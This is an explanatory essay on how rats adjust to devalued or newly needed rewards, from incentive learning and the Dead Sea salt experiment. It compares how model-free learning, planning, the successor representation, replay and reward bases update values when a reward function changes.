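The usual ways of devaluing food tend to hide the animal's need to taste the food again before it acts on the change. A rat that eats pellets before an illness-inducing injection on three separate days tastes them again after its first illness. A rat that eats its fill of one food before the test tastes that food while becoming full. Both procedures let the animal revise its estimate of the food's value, so the need for a second taste appears only when an experimenter changes the reward and prevents further contact with it.

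Rats do not always need to taste a devalued food again before they act on the change. Balleine and colleagues report that Robert Rescorla trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sucrose. He then paired one of the foods with illness once. Without tasting that food again, the rats less often performed the response that had earned it. Rescorla's experiments, published in 1992 and 1994, challenged the claim that incentive learning is necessary. The most likely explanation for the disagreement involves a part of the apparatus that Balleine had not set out to study.

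### The lever and the magazine flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiments, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to collect a food pellet from a recess called the magazine. Both responses were learned, but a change in hunger between training and testing affected them differently. According to a 2002 review by Dickinson and Balleine, quoted by Byrnes, rats that were trained hungry and tested full, and had never eaten the food while full, kept pressing the lever but did not enter the magazine. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but entered the magazine often.

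In the same test, then, a rat could work for food as if it were hungry but not look for it, as if it were full. Similarly, in the taste-aversion studies, rats opened the flap less after illness whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again, but they pressed the lever less only if they had.

Rescorla's apparatus had no flap, so the lever press or chain pull came immediately before the food. Balleine and colleagues argue that responses close to the reward can adjust directly, while responses earlier in the sequence require incentive learning. In 1995, Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson removed the flap from their apparatus and found that lever pressing now changed directly with hunger. This supports the explanation well, but a complete test would also add a flap to Rescorla's apparatus and check whether his rats then needed to taste the food again after illness.

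The 1995 researchers also trained rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for a pellet, or to do the reverse. When the rats were full of ordinary chow, they made the second response less often, but the first did not fall. Eating pellets while full reduced the first response but had no additional effect on the second. Because the lever and the chain could each come first or last, the result depended on a response's position, not on the particular movement. This setup had no flap, so the smell of food behind one can't explain the result either.

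Illness produces the same pattern. In the 2005 experiment with a chain and a lever, illness after sucrose reduced only the second response in the sequence. In a companion experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately after training and then let half of them taste sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first response but did not change the second.

In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine explain such differences by proposing two influences on behavior. The first comes from stimuli associated with food, and its strength depends directly on the animal's current needs. The second comes from knowing what an action produces and what that outcome is worth, and the animal has to learn the worth by experience. The first influence would dominate close to the food, where the associated stimuli are strongest.

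Dickinson's return to the market also fits this account. The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* quote an earlier version of the story, in which his appetite faded when he saw the sliced melon, before he took a bite. The old estimate led him to walk to the market, but the aversion began to affect him once the fruit was in front of him.

### When rats adjust without the experience

Shipley and Colwill (1996) trained hungry rats to make one response for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. In extinction, the rats preferred the sucrose response when thirsty but not when hungry. Letting them drink sucrose while thirsty before the test did not strengthen the preference. Both findings contradict Dickinson and Dawson, who had found that thirsty rats favored sucrose solution only after drinking it in that state.

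Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that Shipley and Colwill's rats had already learned in their home cages that water was good to drink when they were thirsty. The rats could have extended that knowledge to the 8% sucrose solution in the experiment, which may have tasted similar enough to water. Lopez and colleagues used stronger solutions, at 20%, with added lemon or quinine, which would have been harder to confuse with water.

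This explanation is plausible, but Lopez and Paredes-Olay did not test it, and researchers could explain away many failures of the theory by saying that the reward resembled a familiar food or drink. A direct test would vary the sucrose concentration and keep the rest of the training the same. If the explanation is right, rats should need experience with strong sucrose but not with weak sucrose.

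The shift from thirst to hunger is another apparent exception. Thirsty rats worked for sucrose with one response and for salt water with another, then favored the sucrose response as soon as they were hungry. Here, too, earlier experience may explain the result. Niv, Dayan and Joel, in *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, point out that thirsty rats eat less of their dry chow, so over time they also become short of food. If so, the rats had probably tasted sucrose while partly hungry during training.

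### Hunger and thirst after long training

Incentive learning matters less as training continues. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets. After moderate training, reducing the rats' hunger lowered pressing only if they had previously eaten pellets while full. Niv and colleagues report that after extensive training, full rats pressed somewhat less than hungry ones whether or not they had that experience.

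There are at least three ways to explain why an overtrained rat presses less when full:

- The food may be worth less to the rat.
- A full rat may be less inclined to do anything vigorous.
- Hunger may have become part of the situation that triggers the response, so that a full rat finds itself in a less familiar situation and the trigger is weaker. Psychologists call this a generalization decrement.

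All three predict a drop when a hungry rat becomes full, so Niv and colleagues looked for changes of state where the predictions differ.

In Niv and colleagues' first experiment, hungry rats pressed a single lever for sucrose solution over fifteen sessions, most of them on a 30-second interval schedule. The researchers then tested six of the rats hungry and seven thirsty. The thirsty rats pressed less in extinction (p < 0.05), but when they could drink freely afterwards, they took about as much sucrose as the hungry rats, so a loss of appetite for sucrose can't explain the drop. Niv and colleagues attribute it to the changed situation, since the rats had always been hungry when they pressed during training.

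The second experiment used nineteen rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. Some earned sucrose pellets and others sucrose solution. Thirst then made rats drink more of the solution but did not make them eat more pellets. If thirst affected pressing by changing the value of the outcome, only the rats trained with the solution should have pressed more when thirsty. Thirst had no detectable effect on pressing in either group. Niv and colleagues suggest that thirst made the rats more active but the unfamiliar state weakened the trigger for pressing, and that these two effects canceled out.

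That second result is weak evidence by itself. Each group had only four or five rats, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the canceling effects were proposed after the result was known. The rats had also never tasted sucrose while thirsty, so even goal-directed rats might not have adjusted. Niv and colleagues reply that moderately trained rats without such experience keep pressing as before when their bodily state changes, whereas the overtrained rats in the first experiment pressed less. The moderately trained rats in this comparison come from other researchers' experiments.

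Still, the thirsty rats in the first experiment pressed less for a drink they wanted as much as ever. A drop in pressing after a change in hunger or thirst therefore does not by itself show goal-directed action, in which the animal takes the outcome's new value into account.

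## Do cues that predict a reward change value when the reward does?

Rats also learn about events they cannot control. If a light always comes on just before pellets arrive, a hungry rat starts going to the food tray when it sees the light, even though going there early doesn't make the pellets arrive sooner. Psychologists call this Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov.

Once the light predicts food, experimenters can play a tone before the light and give no food on those trials. The rat comes to respond to the tone as well, although food has never followed it. Learning about the light is called first-order conditioning, and learning about the tone is called second-order conditioning.

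### Holland and Rescorla's experiment

Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla (1975) tested whether devaluing a food changes rats' responses to cues that predict it directly and to cues that predict it only through another cue. Some rats heard a tone and then received pellets. Other rats heard the same tone before a different cue that already predicted pellets. The experimenters then devalued the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with high-speed rotation, which gives rats motion sickness.

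When the tone was played again, rats that had heard it directly before food responded less than control rats. Rats that had heard it paired only with the other cue responded as much as their controls, so fullness or sickness can't have made the rats sluggish in general. The drop in the first group was modest. Later experiments in Holland's laboratory often found modest drops too, with rats that ate almost none of a devalued food still going to the tray fairly often when its cue appeared.

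*Do rats learn conditional independence?* explains that the drop suggests the first-order tone worked through some representation of the food. The second-order tone seems to have worked without one.

### Value that has spread backwards

This difference matters because one of the main theories of learned value works by passing value from one cue to the one before it. In temporal-difference learning, a common form of model-free learning, an agent updates the value *V* of a cue whenever something follows it:

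*V*(cue) ← *V*(cue) + α[*r* + γ*V*(next cue) − *V*(cue)]

Here *r* is the reward that follows, α sets the speed of learning, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose food is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The value of a light that comes just before food moves toward 10. A tone that comes before the light is not itself paired with food, but its value moves toward 0.9 × 10 = 9. Temporal-difference learning can therefore predict second-order conditioning. *SSCC TD*, which simulates such experiments, notes that the older Rescorla-Wagner model cannot predict it, because that model learns only from the gap between a predicted and an actual outcome.

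Suppose the food becomes worthless while both cues are absent. The update runs only when the agent meets a cue, so the light keeps its value of 10 and the tone keeps its value of 9. A planner that predicted "tone, then light, then food" would lower both values at once. Holland and Rescorla's rats matched neither pattern. They responded less to the cue that came just before the food but kept responding to the earlier cue, as if the earlier cue had received its value from the later one and that value no longer depended on the food.

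The tone's distance from the food is not enough to explain this. A related procedure, sensory preconditioning, reverses the order of training. The rat first experiences the tone and light together, and only later learns that the light predicts food. The light has no value yet when the rat learns about the tone, so the rat can learn only that the two go together. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, report that devaluing the food does reduce responses to the tone in this case. Presenting the light repeatedly without food also reduces responses to the tone after sensory preconditioning, but usually not after second-order conditioning.

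Second-order responses usually don't depend on the first cue, but they do if the two cues appear at the same time or are alike. For example, pigeons learned to peck a white light that led to grain, then a blue light that preceded the white one. They pecked the blue light less after the white light stopped leading to grain. A second-order cue may also convey more than how much the reward is worth. Gostolupce and colleagues cite evidence from hungry and thirsty rats that such cues become linked to the particular kind of motivation that the reward involved.

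### One cue, several responses

Whether a first-order cue appears to have lost its value depends on which response the experimenter measures. Kerfoot and colleagues (2007) delivered sucrose straight into rats' mouths after a tone, then made some of the rats ill once after sucrose. When these rats next heard the tone, followed only by plain water, they gaped, as rats do at a disgusting taste, instead of licking as if expecting something pleasant. They had never gaped at the tone or at sucrose before, so they can't have been repeating an old response. Visits to a food tray usually change much less than these mouth movements.

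Long training can make lever pressing less sensitive to devaluation, but it doesn't seem to have that effect on responses to a food cue. In several experiments, Holland found that rats' responses to such a cue were at least as sensitive to devaluation after extended training as after brief training.

But a cue can still prompt an animal to work for a food it no longer wants. Holland (2004) taught rats two cues and two responses, each associated with one of two foods, and then paired one food with illness. The rats worked less for that food and visited the tray less during its cue. Yet playing the cue still increased the response that had earned the devalued food, by as much as ever. In Panayi and Killcross's experiment, a full stomach abolished this effect. Results from people are mixed as well. Eder and Dignath (2015), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following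 outcome devaluation*, note that in earlier studies the effect survived the devaluation of food and drugs but not of money. They found that it disappeared for food too if the devalued food had become aversive.

A cue can act as a reward. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that a visual cue preceded sugar water, paired the sugar water with illness, and then gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed it. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and had therefore entered the rats' reward function. The result doesn't require that conclusion, because an agent with a fixed reward function would also press for the cue if it had stored a high value for it and the illness had not changed that value.

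Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve stored value. Over long training, the animal's prediction may lose detail, which they call defocusing, so that a cue that once predicted "sucrose" now predicts only "tasty food". An aversion specific to sucrose would then not affect the prediction, and the animal would keep responding even though it was still predicting an outcome. Dayan and Berridge suggest testing this with rewards from different categories. A cue that predicts food in general should increase work for other foods, but not for a drug or a drink without calories, whereas a cue with only a stored value should increase work for all of them.

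### Approaching the cue instead of the food

When a lever slides out of the wall to signal food, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the food tray. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and gnaw it. Gnawing the lever doesn't produce food, so sign-tracking seems like a behavior that might not change when the food's value does.

Some evidence supports this. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats that kept responding to a light after illness had devalued the food it predicted tended to be sign-trackers, the ones that approached levers. Dayan and Berridge cite a 2011 experiment in which the cue substantially raised dopamine release only in sign-trackers. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many researchers believe carries the error signal for model-free learning.

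However, the most dramatic known change in a cue's value is a change in sign-tracking, and it happened in both kinds of rat.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught twelve female rats that a cue predicted a disgustingly salty solution, then made the rats need salt. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't normally drink water that salty, so the researchers squirted it, and a sucrose solution, into their mouths through a tube in the cheek. A metal lever appeared with a sound before each squirt of salt solution. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before each squirt of sucrose, and a third lever predicted nothing.

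Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sucrose lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

One night, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that together mimic the signals of severe sodium loss. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had presumably never been in this state. The next day the levers appeared again, at first with no squirts. Although the strong salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them, the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day.

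The experimenters scored each appearance of a lever by counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting signs of avoidance. The score for the salt lever went from clearly negative to clearly positive. The score for the sucrose lever barely changed, and the rats went on ignoring the third lever, so general excitement can't explain the change. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sucrose lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever's score rose.

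Two other measures fit this interpretation. More than 80% of the rats licked their lips or paws toward the end of the salt lever's appearance, as rats do with pleasant tastes. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats reacted to the salt with 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before, but the lever became no more attractive, because it had already taken on its new value before the rats tasted the salt again.

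Five days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, they were much less drawn to the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge stress that the rats had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime. But the rats had free access to a 3% salt solution during their recovery, and they drank less of it as their need faded. They could have learned something from drinking it, so their return to avoiding the lever is weaker evidence than their first approach to it.

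The result also occurs when the cue is a place rather than a lever. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. With both drinks gone, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment.

### What happens in the brain

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active neurons. The salt lever and sodium need together raised Fos by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and by more than 450% in the midbrain area that supplies it with dopamine. Sodium need without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The rats were split among four conditions, so the groups were small. The rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region, was not statistically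 significant.

Fos shows where neurons were active, but part of that activity could have come from approaching and gnawing the lever. An earlier experiment by Tindell and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by using a sound that rats could not approach. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fired more only when rats heard the sound that predicted salt while they needed sodium.

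Other studies recorded dopamine while animals tasted salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sucrose did. In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) restricted the same mice's water, then their salt, then their water again. When the mice were thirsty, dopamine activity rose as they drank water, while strong salt water produced a brief rise and then a fall below baseline. When they lacked salt, dopamine activity rose with salt and fell with water. The pattern reversed again when thirst returned.

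These recordings show that the bodily state changes the response to the reward itself. They don't show that a cue's value changes before the animal tastes the reward in that state, because the mice were already drinking. Ozawa and colleagues reproduced their results with a learning model in which the reward for a drink is how much closer it brings the body to its ideal balance of water and sodium. The model's reward changes with need immediately, but its stored values change only after a drink. A rat that learned this way would have avoided the salt lever until it had tasted the salt again.

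### How could a cue gain a value that the animal has never experienced?

Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that the brain keeps the learned value and adjusts it for the state of the body when the cue appears. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, the cue's value is roughly

*r* + log κ + γ*V*(next)

where *r* comes from past learning and κ represents the bodily state. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. If *r* is −3 and a new need raises κ to 150, the first two terms add up to about +2, and the rat approaches.

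Dayan and Berridge point out that this gives the size of the change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. The rats changed their response to the salt lever but not to the other two, so the adjustment must depend on which taste each lever predicts. Beren Millidge's reward-basis model handles this by storing a separate value for each kind of reward. Dayan and Berridge argue that the lever must bring back the sensation of saltiness separately from the memory that it was nasty, and that the brain then evaluates that saltiness for the body's present state. They call this model-based because it starts from a prediction of a specific outcome, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for it.

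The process that changes a cue's value may be fairly simple. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study in which rats still adjusted to a new need for salt after surgical removal of their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. A cue might only need to activate some of the same circuits as the taste it predicts.

In the incentive-learning experiments, as in many others, lever pressing changes only after the rat has tasted the food in its new state. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this is because planning relies on remembered values, which a rat in a new state lacks. They also discuss a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) that the planning system does estimate the new value, but with high uncertainty because the state is new. A model-free habit, which takes no account of the new state, then controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the food. Responses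 to a cue could avoid this problem because predicting a reward from a cue does not involve the added uncertainty about what an action will produce. The 2005 proposal fits poorly with the taste-aversion experiment in which rats needed a second taste after only one session of lever pressing, since one session seems too short to build a strong habit.

### Byrnes's two routes

Byrnes divides the brain's learned predictions differently in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In this account, one large predictor estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, which Byrnes calls valence. Hundreds of much smaller predictors each predict one bodily reaction, such as salivation or nausea. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem use these predictions along with the state of the body.

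A change in bodily state can therefore alter behavior by two routes:

- The valence predictor can respond differently, but only if past experience has taught it that the state matters. A rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty can use this route.
- The bodily predictions can stay the same while the innate circuits respond to them differently. The salt lever makes the rat expect salt whether or not it needs any, and a circuit that favors salt during a shortage turns that expectation into attraction.

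Byrnes proposes that the bodily predictions fade within seconds, or when something else happens between the cue and the reward, while valence can predict much further ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came as the lever retracted. In the incentive-learning experiments, the magazine flap came between pressing and drinking, so the innate circuits had no signal at the moment of pressing that a drink was coming.

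Byrnes objects to calling the second route model-based, because an innate rule such as "salt is good when you lack it" predicts nothing about the world. The dispute is partly about terminology, since in both accounts the cue supplies specific information and the body's state determines what that information is worth. But they explain differently why lever pressing lags behind. Byrnes attributes the lag mainly to the delay before the reward, while Dayan and Berridge point to how animals evaluate the outcomes of their actions.

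In January 2026, Byrnes added that the original version had been too simple in using Dickinson's watermelon to show that nausea predictions don't reach far. After Dickinson had gagged on the melon, even the distant idea of it would probably have made him nauseous, so some bodily predictions in humans must reach further than Byrnes had claimed. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several nausea predictors, some of which respond only to real sensations, and that tasting the melon let these train others that also respond to imagined sensations. Byrnes still holds that valence generally reaches further than bodily predictions do.

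### A lever that rats press for salt without tasting it

A 1968 experiment by Krieckhaus and Wolf seems to contradict the claim that lever pressing changes only after an animal has experienced the reward in its new state. In it, sodium-depleted rats pressed more on a lever that had delivered salt solution, before they had tasted salt while depleted. Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) reproduced the effect and then tested whether it depended on what the lever had produced.

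In Byrnes's simplified description, rats could reach salt water through one door and plain water through another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the lever opened the water door and the salt door opened by itself. The two doors opened equally often. The experimenters then sealed both doors, disconnected the lever and induced a salt need.

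Rats whose lever had brought only plain water pressed it as often as rats whose lever had brought salt. Yet the need for salt increased pressing, and more so in rats that had tasted more salt during training.

Byrnes explains this by treating the cage as a cue. The cage had been present whenever the rats drank salt water, so being in it made them expect salt, their innate circuits produced excitement, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. On this reading, the rats' pressing changed at once because the value of their surroundings had changed, not because they knew what the lever did. Krieckhaus and Wolf's result therefore doesn't show that rats can plan for a need they have never had.

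### What would separate the accounts

Byrnes also raises the less exciting possibility that the rats had already learned that salt is good when they lack it. They may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their food may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have extended what they learned to the extremely salty solution. Experimenters could test this by keeping rats' sodium steady from birth and keeping salty tastes out of their food. If these rats still approached the salt lever the first time they were short of salt, earlier learning could not be the reason.

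Experimenters could test the role of delay by leaving several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt. Byrnes's account predicts that this delay would greatly weaken the sudden attraction. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether instant revaluation can work across a delay, so either result would fit their account.

A stronger test would let rats press a lever that squirts salt water directly into the mouth, with a second response that earns a different taste in the same cage. If delay before the reward holds lever pressing back, newly salt-depleted rats should favor the salt response before tasting salt again. If rats instead have trouble evaluating the outcomes of actions from memory, they should favor it only after tasting salt again. The second response is essential because Dickinson and Nicholas showed that salt need can raise pressing on any lever in a cage where rats have tasted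 salt. Colwill and Rescorla (1990) found that illness almost abolished lever pressing when the reward had gone straight into the rat's mouth, which gives some support to the delay explanation, although their rats were not in a new bodily state.

Second-order conditioning could provide another test. Experimenters could play a tone before the salt lever appears while salt is still disgusting, then deplete the rats of sodium and play the tone by itself. If the tone makes the rats expect saltiness, it should become attractive along with the lever. If it has only acquired the lever's negative value, as Holland and Rescorla's result suggests, the rats should still avoid the tone even though they now gnaw the lever.

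## Which learned quantities change when the reward function changes?

Rats sometimes act on a changed reward immediately, and sometimes only after tasting the food or working for it again. Learning algorithms differ in a similar way because they store different quantities, and changing the reward function directly changes only some of them. A small example lets us compare the quantities each algorithm stores.

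A rat can press a lever to get access to the food magazine, or it can groom, which is worth 2. Pressing itself yields no reward, but entering the magazine yields 10. A reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 of its size. After long training, the stored value of entering is 10 and the stored value of pressing is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the rat presses. Then the reward for entering drops to 0 while the rat is somewhere else. Pressing now leads to no reward, so the rat would do better to groom.

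### Values that change only with practice

A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation. Written for actions instead of cues, the temporal-difference update is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the stored value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action. As before, *r* is the reward that follows action *a*, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, here 0.9.

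The reward function enters this equation only through *r*, so the 9 and the 10 don't change until the rat returns to the lever and magazine.

Suppose it does return and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first press, the term in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so the value of pressing stays at 9. The rat then enters the magazine, finds nothing, and lowers the value of entering from 10 to 5, but this can't affect the value of pressing until the second press.

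| Full trials since the change | Stored value of pressing | Stored value of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

Pressing falls below grooming only after the fifth full trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, this would take 28 trials. Each extra step between the first action and the food delays the first change by one trial.

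In an extinction test, the magazine is empty for rats in both the devalued and control groups. A model-free learner would therefore slow down at the same pace in either group, so researchers look for a difference between the groups and pay less attention to the decline itself.

Learning about the food away from the lever doesn't help much. If an experimenter put the rat at the magazine until the value of entering fell to 0, the value of pressing would still be 9, and the rat would have to press three more times (lowering that value to 4.5, 2.25 and then 1.13) before it preferred grooming. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) write in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that relearning typically takes several experiences of the whole path from decision to outcome.

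Some model-free agents also store a policy, separate from the values, and adjust it when an action turns out better or worse than expected. On the first trial after the change, pressing turns out exactly as expected, so the agent doesn't adjust its policy at the lever either. Some theories of habit involve no stored values, only a link between situation and response.

### Values computed at the moment of choice

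A planner stores what each action leads to and how rewarding each step is, and works out the values when it has to choose:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the action, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ follows, and "max" selects the best action available in *s*′. The sum covers every situation that could follow. *Q* appears on both sides, so the planner has to apply the equation again at each later step until it reaches the end of the sequence.

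For the rat, this takes two steps. Entering is now worth 0, so pressing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Because grooming is worth 2, a rat that plans this way stops pressing at once.

Long sequences branch into too many paths to search, so planners commonly search a few steps and then use a stored value for everything beyond. A planner that looks one step ahead predicts that pressing leads to the magazine, reads the stored value of 10 there, computes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and presses. It makes the same mistake as the model-free learner, even though its model of the lever is correct. It would stop pressing only if some other experience had lowered the stored value at the magazine.

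In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated such an agent in a maze. The agent first explored without reward, then was repeatedly placed at a newly rewarded spot. Back at the start, it could not determine which way to go, because looking one step ahead did not reach a reward many steps away.

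A short search of this kind could also explain why the rats in Parkinson's experiment pressed a lever for the sugar-water cue. They could have predicted the cue correctly and then used an old value for it.

The incentive-learning experiments suggest that even a full planner needs the new reward value. If its estimate of *R* for entering is still 10, a two-step search returns 9 even when the search makes no errors. A planner in a computer program can avoid this problem by calling the reward function directly, but a planner that uses a learned model of reward can't.

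Daw, Niv and Dayan divide the planner's knowledge into transitions (what follows what), outcomes (which food is in the magazine) and utilities (how much the animal wants that food now). Reinforcement learning usually merges the last two into *R*, as the equation does. Devaluation changes only the utility, so an animal that stores outcomes and utilities separately needs to correct only one number for each food, however many places supply it.

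### Predictions stored apart from rewards

The successor representation is a compromise between storing values and planning. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993. It stores how often each later step will follow, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. For the rat,

*Q*(press) = Σ *H*(press, *x*) *w*(*x*)

where *H*(press, *x*) is the discounted number of times the rat can expect to do *x* after pressing, and *w*(*x*) is the reward for doing *x*. After training, *H*(press, enter) is 0.9 and *w*(enter) is 10, which gives 9. If *w*(enter) changes to 0, the value of pressing is 0 the next time the rat computes it. The predictions don't need to change, because the lever still leads to the magazine.

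The agent still has to learn the new *w*, but it can do so anywhere. Suppose the rat starts at the magazine three times and finds nothing, again with a learning rate of 0.5. Without any presses, the estimate *w*(enter) falls to 1.25 and the value of pressing falls to 1.13, below the value of grooming. The same three visits would leave a model-free learner's value for pressing at 9.

Choosing takes a single multiplication and sum, with no search, but storing the predictions takes memory. A task with 100 situations needs a table of 10,000 predictions. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes the successor representation as a leading hypothesis about what the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contributes to planning.

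However, the predictions depend on the agent's past behavior. Suppose pressing leads to an alcove that contains both the magazine and a drinking tube. The tube has always been dry, so the rat has always entered the magazine, and *H*(press, lick) is 0. Now the reward is 0 for entering the magazine and 10 for licking the tube. A planner computes 0.9 × 10 = 9 and presses. The successor representation gives 0.9 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0, so a rat that uses it grooms instead, even if it has already learned from visits to the alcove that licking is now rewarded and would drink if someone put it back there.

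*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both explain that the stored predictions depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. They give the correct value of that old policy under any new reward function. To get the best values under the new reward, the agent would need predictions for the new best policy, which it can't have learned by following the old one.

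If the stored predictions are accurate for the old policy, the values computed from them can be too low but never higher than what the agent could earn by behaving perfectly. The agent may therefore miss opportunities, but it doesn't pursue rewards that have been removed. Choosing the action with the highest of these values also gives a policy at least as good as the old one. Such an agent thus adapts more easily when a reward is removed than when one is added somewhere it never used to go.

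Changes in the route cause a different error. Russek and colleagues simulated Edward Tolman's detour task, in which a barrier blocks a familiar path through a maze. The agent learned about the barrier while standing next to it. This changed its predictions for that spot but not for the start of the maze, so it still set off toward the barrier. Its predictions for the start would have changed only after it had run into the barrier from further back.

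One remedy is for the agent to store only what follows each single step and rebuild its long-range predictions before every choice. In the simulations, this solved the detour problem but not the drinking-tube problem, because the agent rebuilt its predictions using its past choices.

### Replay

With replay, an agent can learn while it rests by running the temporal-difference update on experiences it has stored or generated from a model. Richard Sutton's Dyna is the best-known algorithm of this kind.

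Suppose the rat learns that the food is now worth 0, then replays the sequence backward, entering first and pressing second. After one pass, entering is worth 5 and pressing 6.75. Over the next three passes, the value of pressing falls to 4.5, 2.81 and 1.69, so four passes are enough for the rat to groom instead of pressing the next time it sees the lever. The rat uses the same stored values as a model-free learner, but an experimenter who watched only the lever might conclude that it had planned.

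Replay helps the rat adjust to a new reward only if the replayed experiences include that reward. Replaying a memory of entering the magazine and receiving 10 reinforces the old values. If real experience has lowered the value of entering to 5, replaying one such memory raises it to 7.5. To avoid this, the agent must either favor recent memories or replace the old reward with its current estimate.

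The agent must also replay enough, and it must replay the right steps. Replaying only the empty magazine would leave the value of pressing at 9. Russek and colleagues tested a replaying agent on a changed reward, a blocked path, and a larger reward placed away from the usual route. The agent solved all three tasks with plenty of replay and none with too little.

Russek and colleagues also combined replay with the successor representation. This agent stores which situation followed which action, but not the reward, so it has no outdated rewards to replay. When it replays a step, it finds the next action that would be best under the current rewards and shifts its predictions toward that action. In the alcove example, one replayed press at a learning rate of 0.5 would lower *H*(press, enter) to 0.45 and raise *H*(press, lick) to 0.45. Pressing would then be worth 4.5, more than grooming. In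 the maze with the larger reward off the usual route, the agent took the shortest path to the new reward after replaying 10,000 randomly chosen steps. Without enough replay, it could still adapt to a changed reward on a familiar route.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

Beren Millidge's reward bases keep model-free values but divide them up. The agent learns one set of values for each component of reward, such as food, water or comfort, and adds them together with weights that reflect its current needs:

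*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *m*₁*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *m*₂*Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + …

In the example, pressing has a food value of 9 and a comfort value of 0, while grooming has a food value of 0 and a comfort value of 2. With both weights at 1, pressing has the higher total, 9 to 2. If the food weight drops to 0, grooming has the higher total, 2 to 0. If the food weight returns to 1, the total for pressing immediately returns to 9, because the agent never erased the food value it had learned.

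The sum is exact if the new reward is a weighted combination of the components and the policy stays fixed. It fails when the new reward distinguishes between outcomes that share a component. Suppose one lever earns pellets, another earns sucrose, and both outcomes count toward a single "food" value. If pellets become sickening, reducing the food weight makes both levers worthless, whereas rats in such experiments often abandon only the lever for the spoiled food. To do the same, the agent would have needed separate values for pellets and sucrose from the start.

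Millidge writes in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that reward bases take less memory than the successor representation but are less flexible. With 100 situations and three kinds of reward, the agent stores 300 values instead of 10,000 predictions. Choosing the action with the highest combined value does not always give an optimal policy, although Millidge writes that it does, because each stored value assumes the old policy. An agent using reward bases would therefore miss the drinking tube for the same reason as one using the successor representation.

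*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a closely related method called successor features, in which an agent predicts how much of each feature it will encounter and multiplies each prediction by that feature's reward. If the features are the reward components, the two methods store the same numbers.

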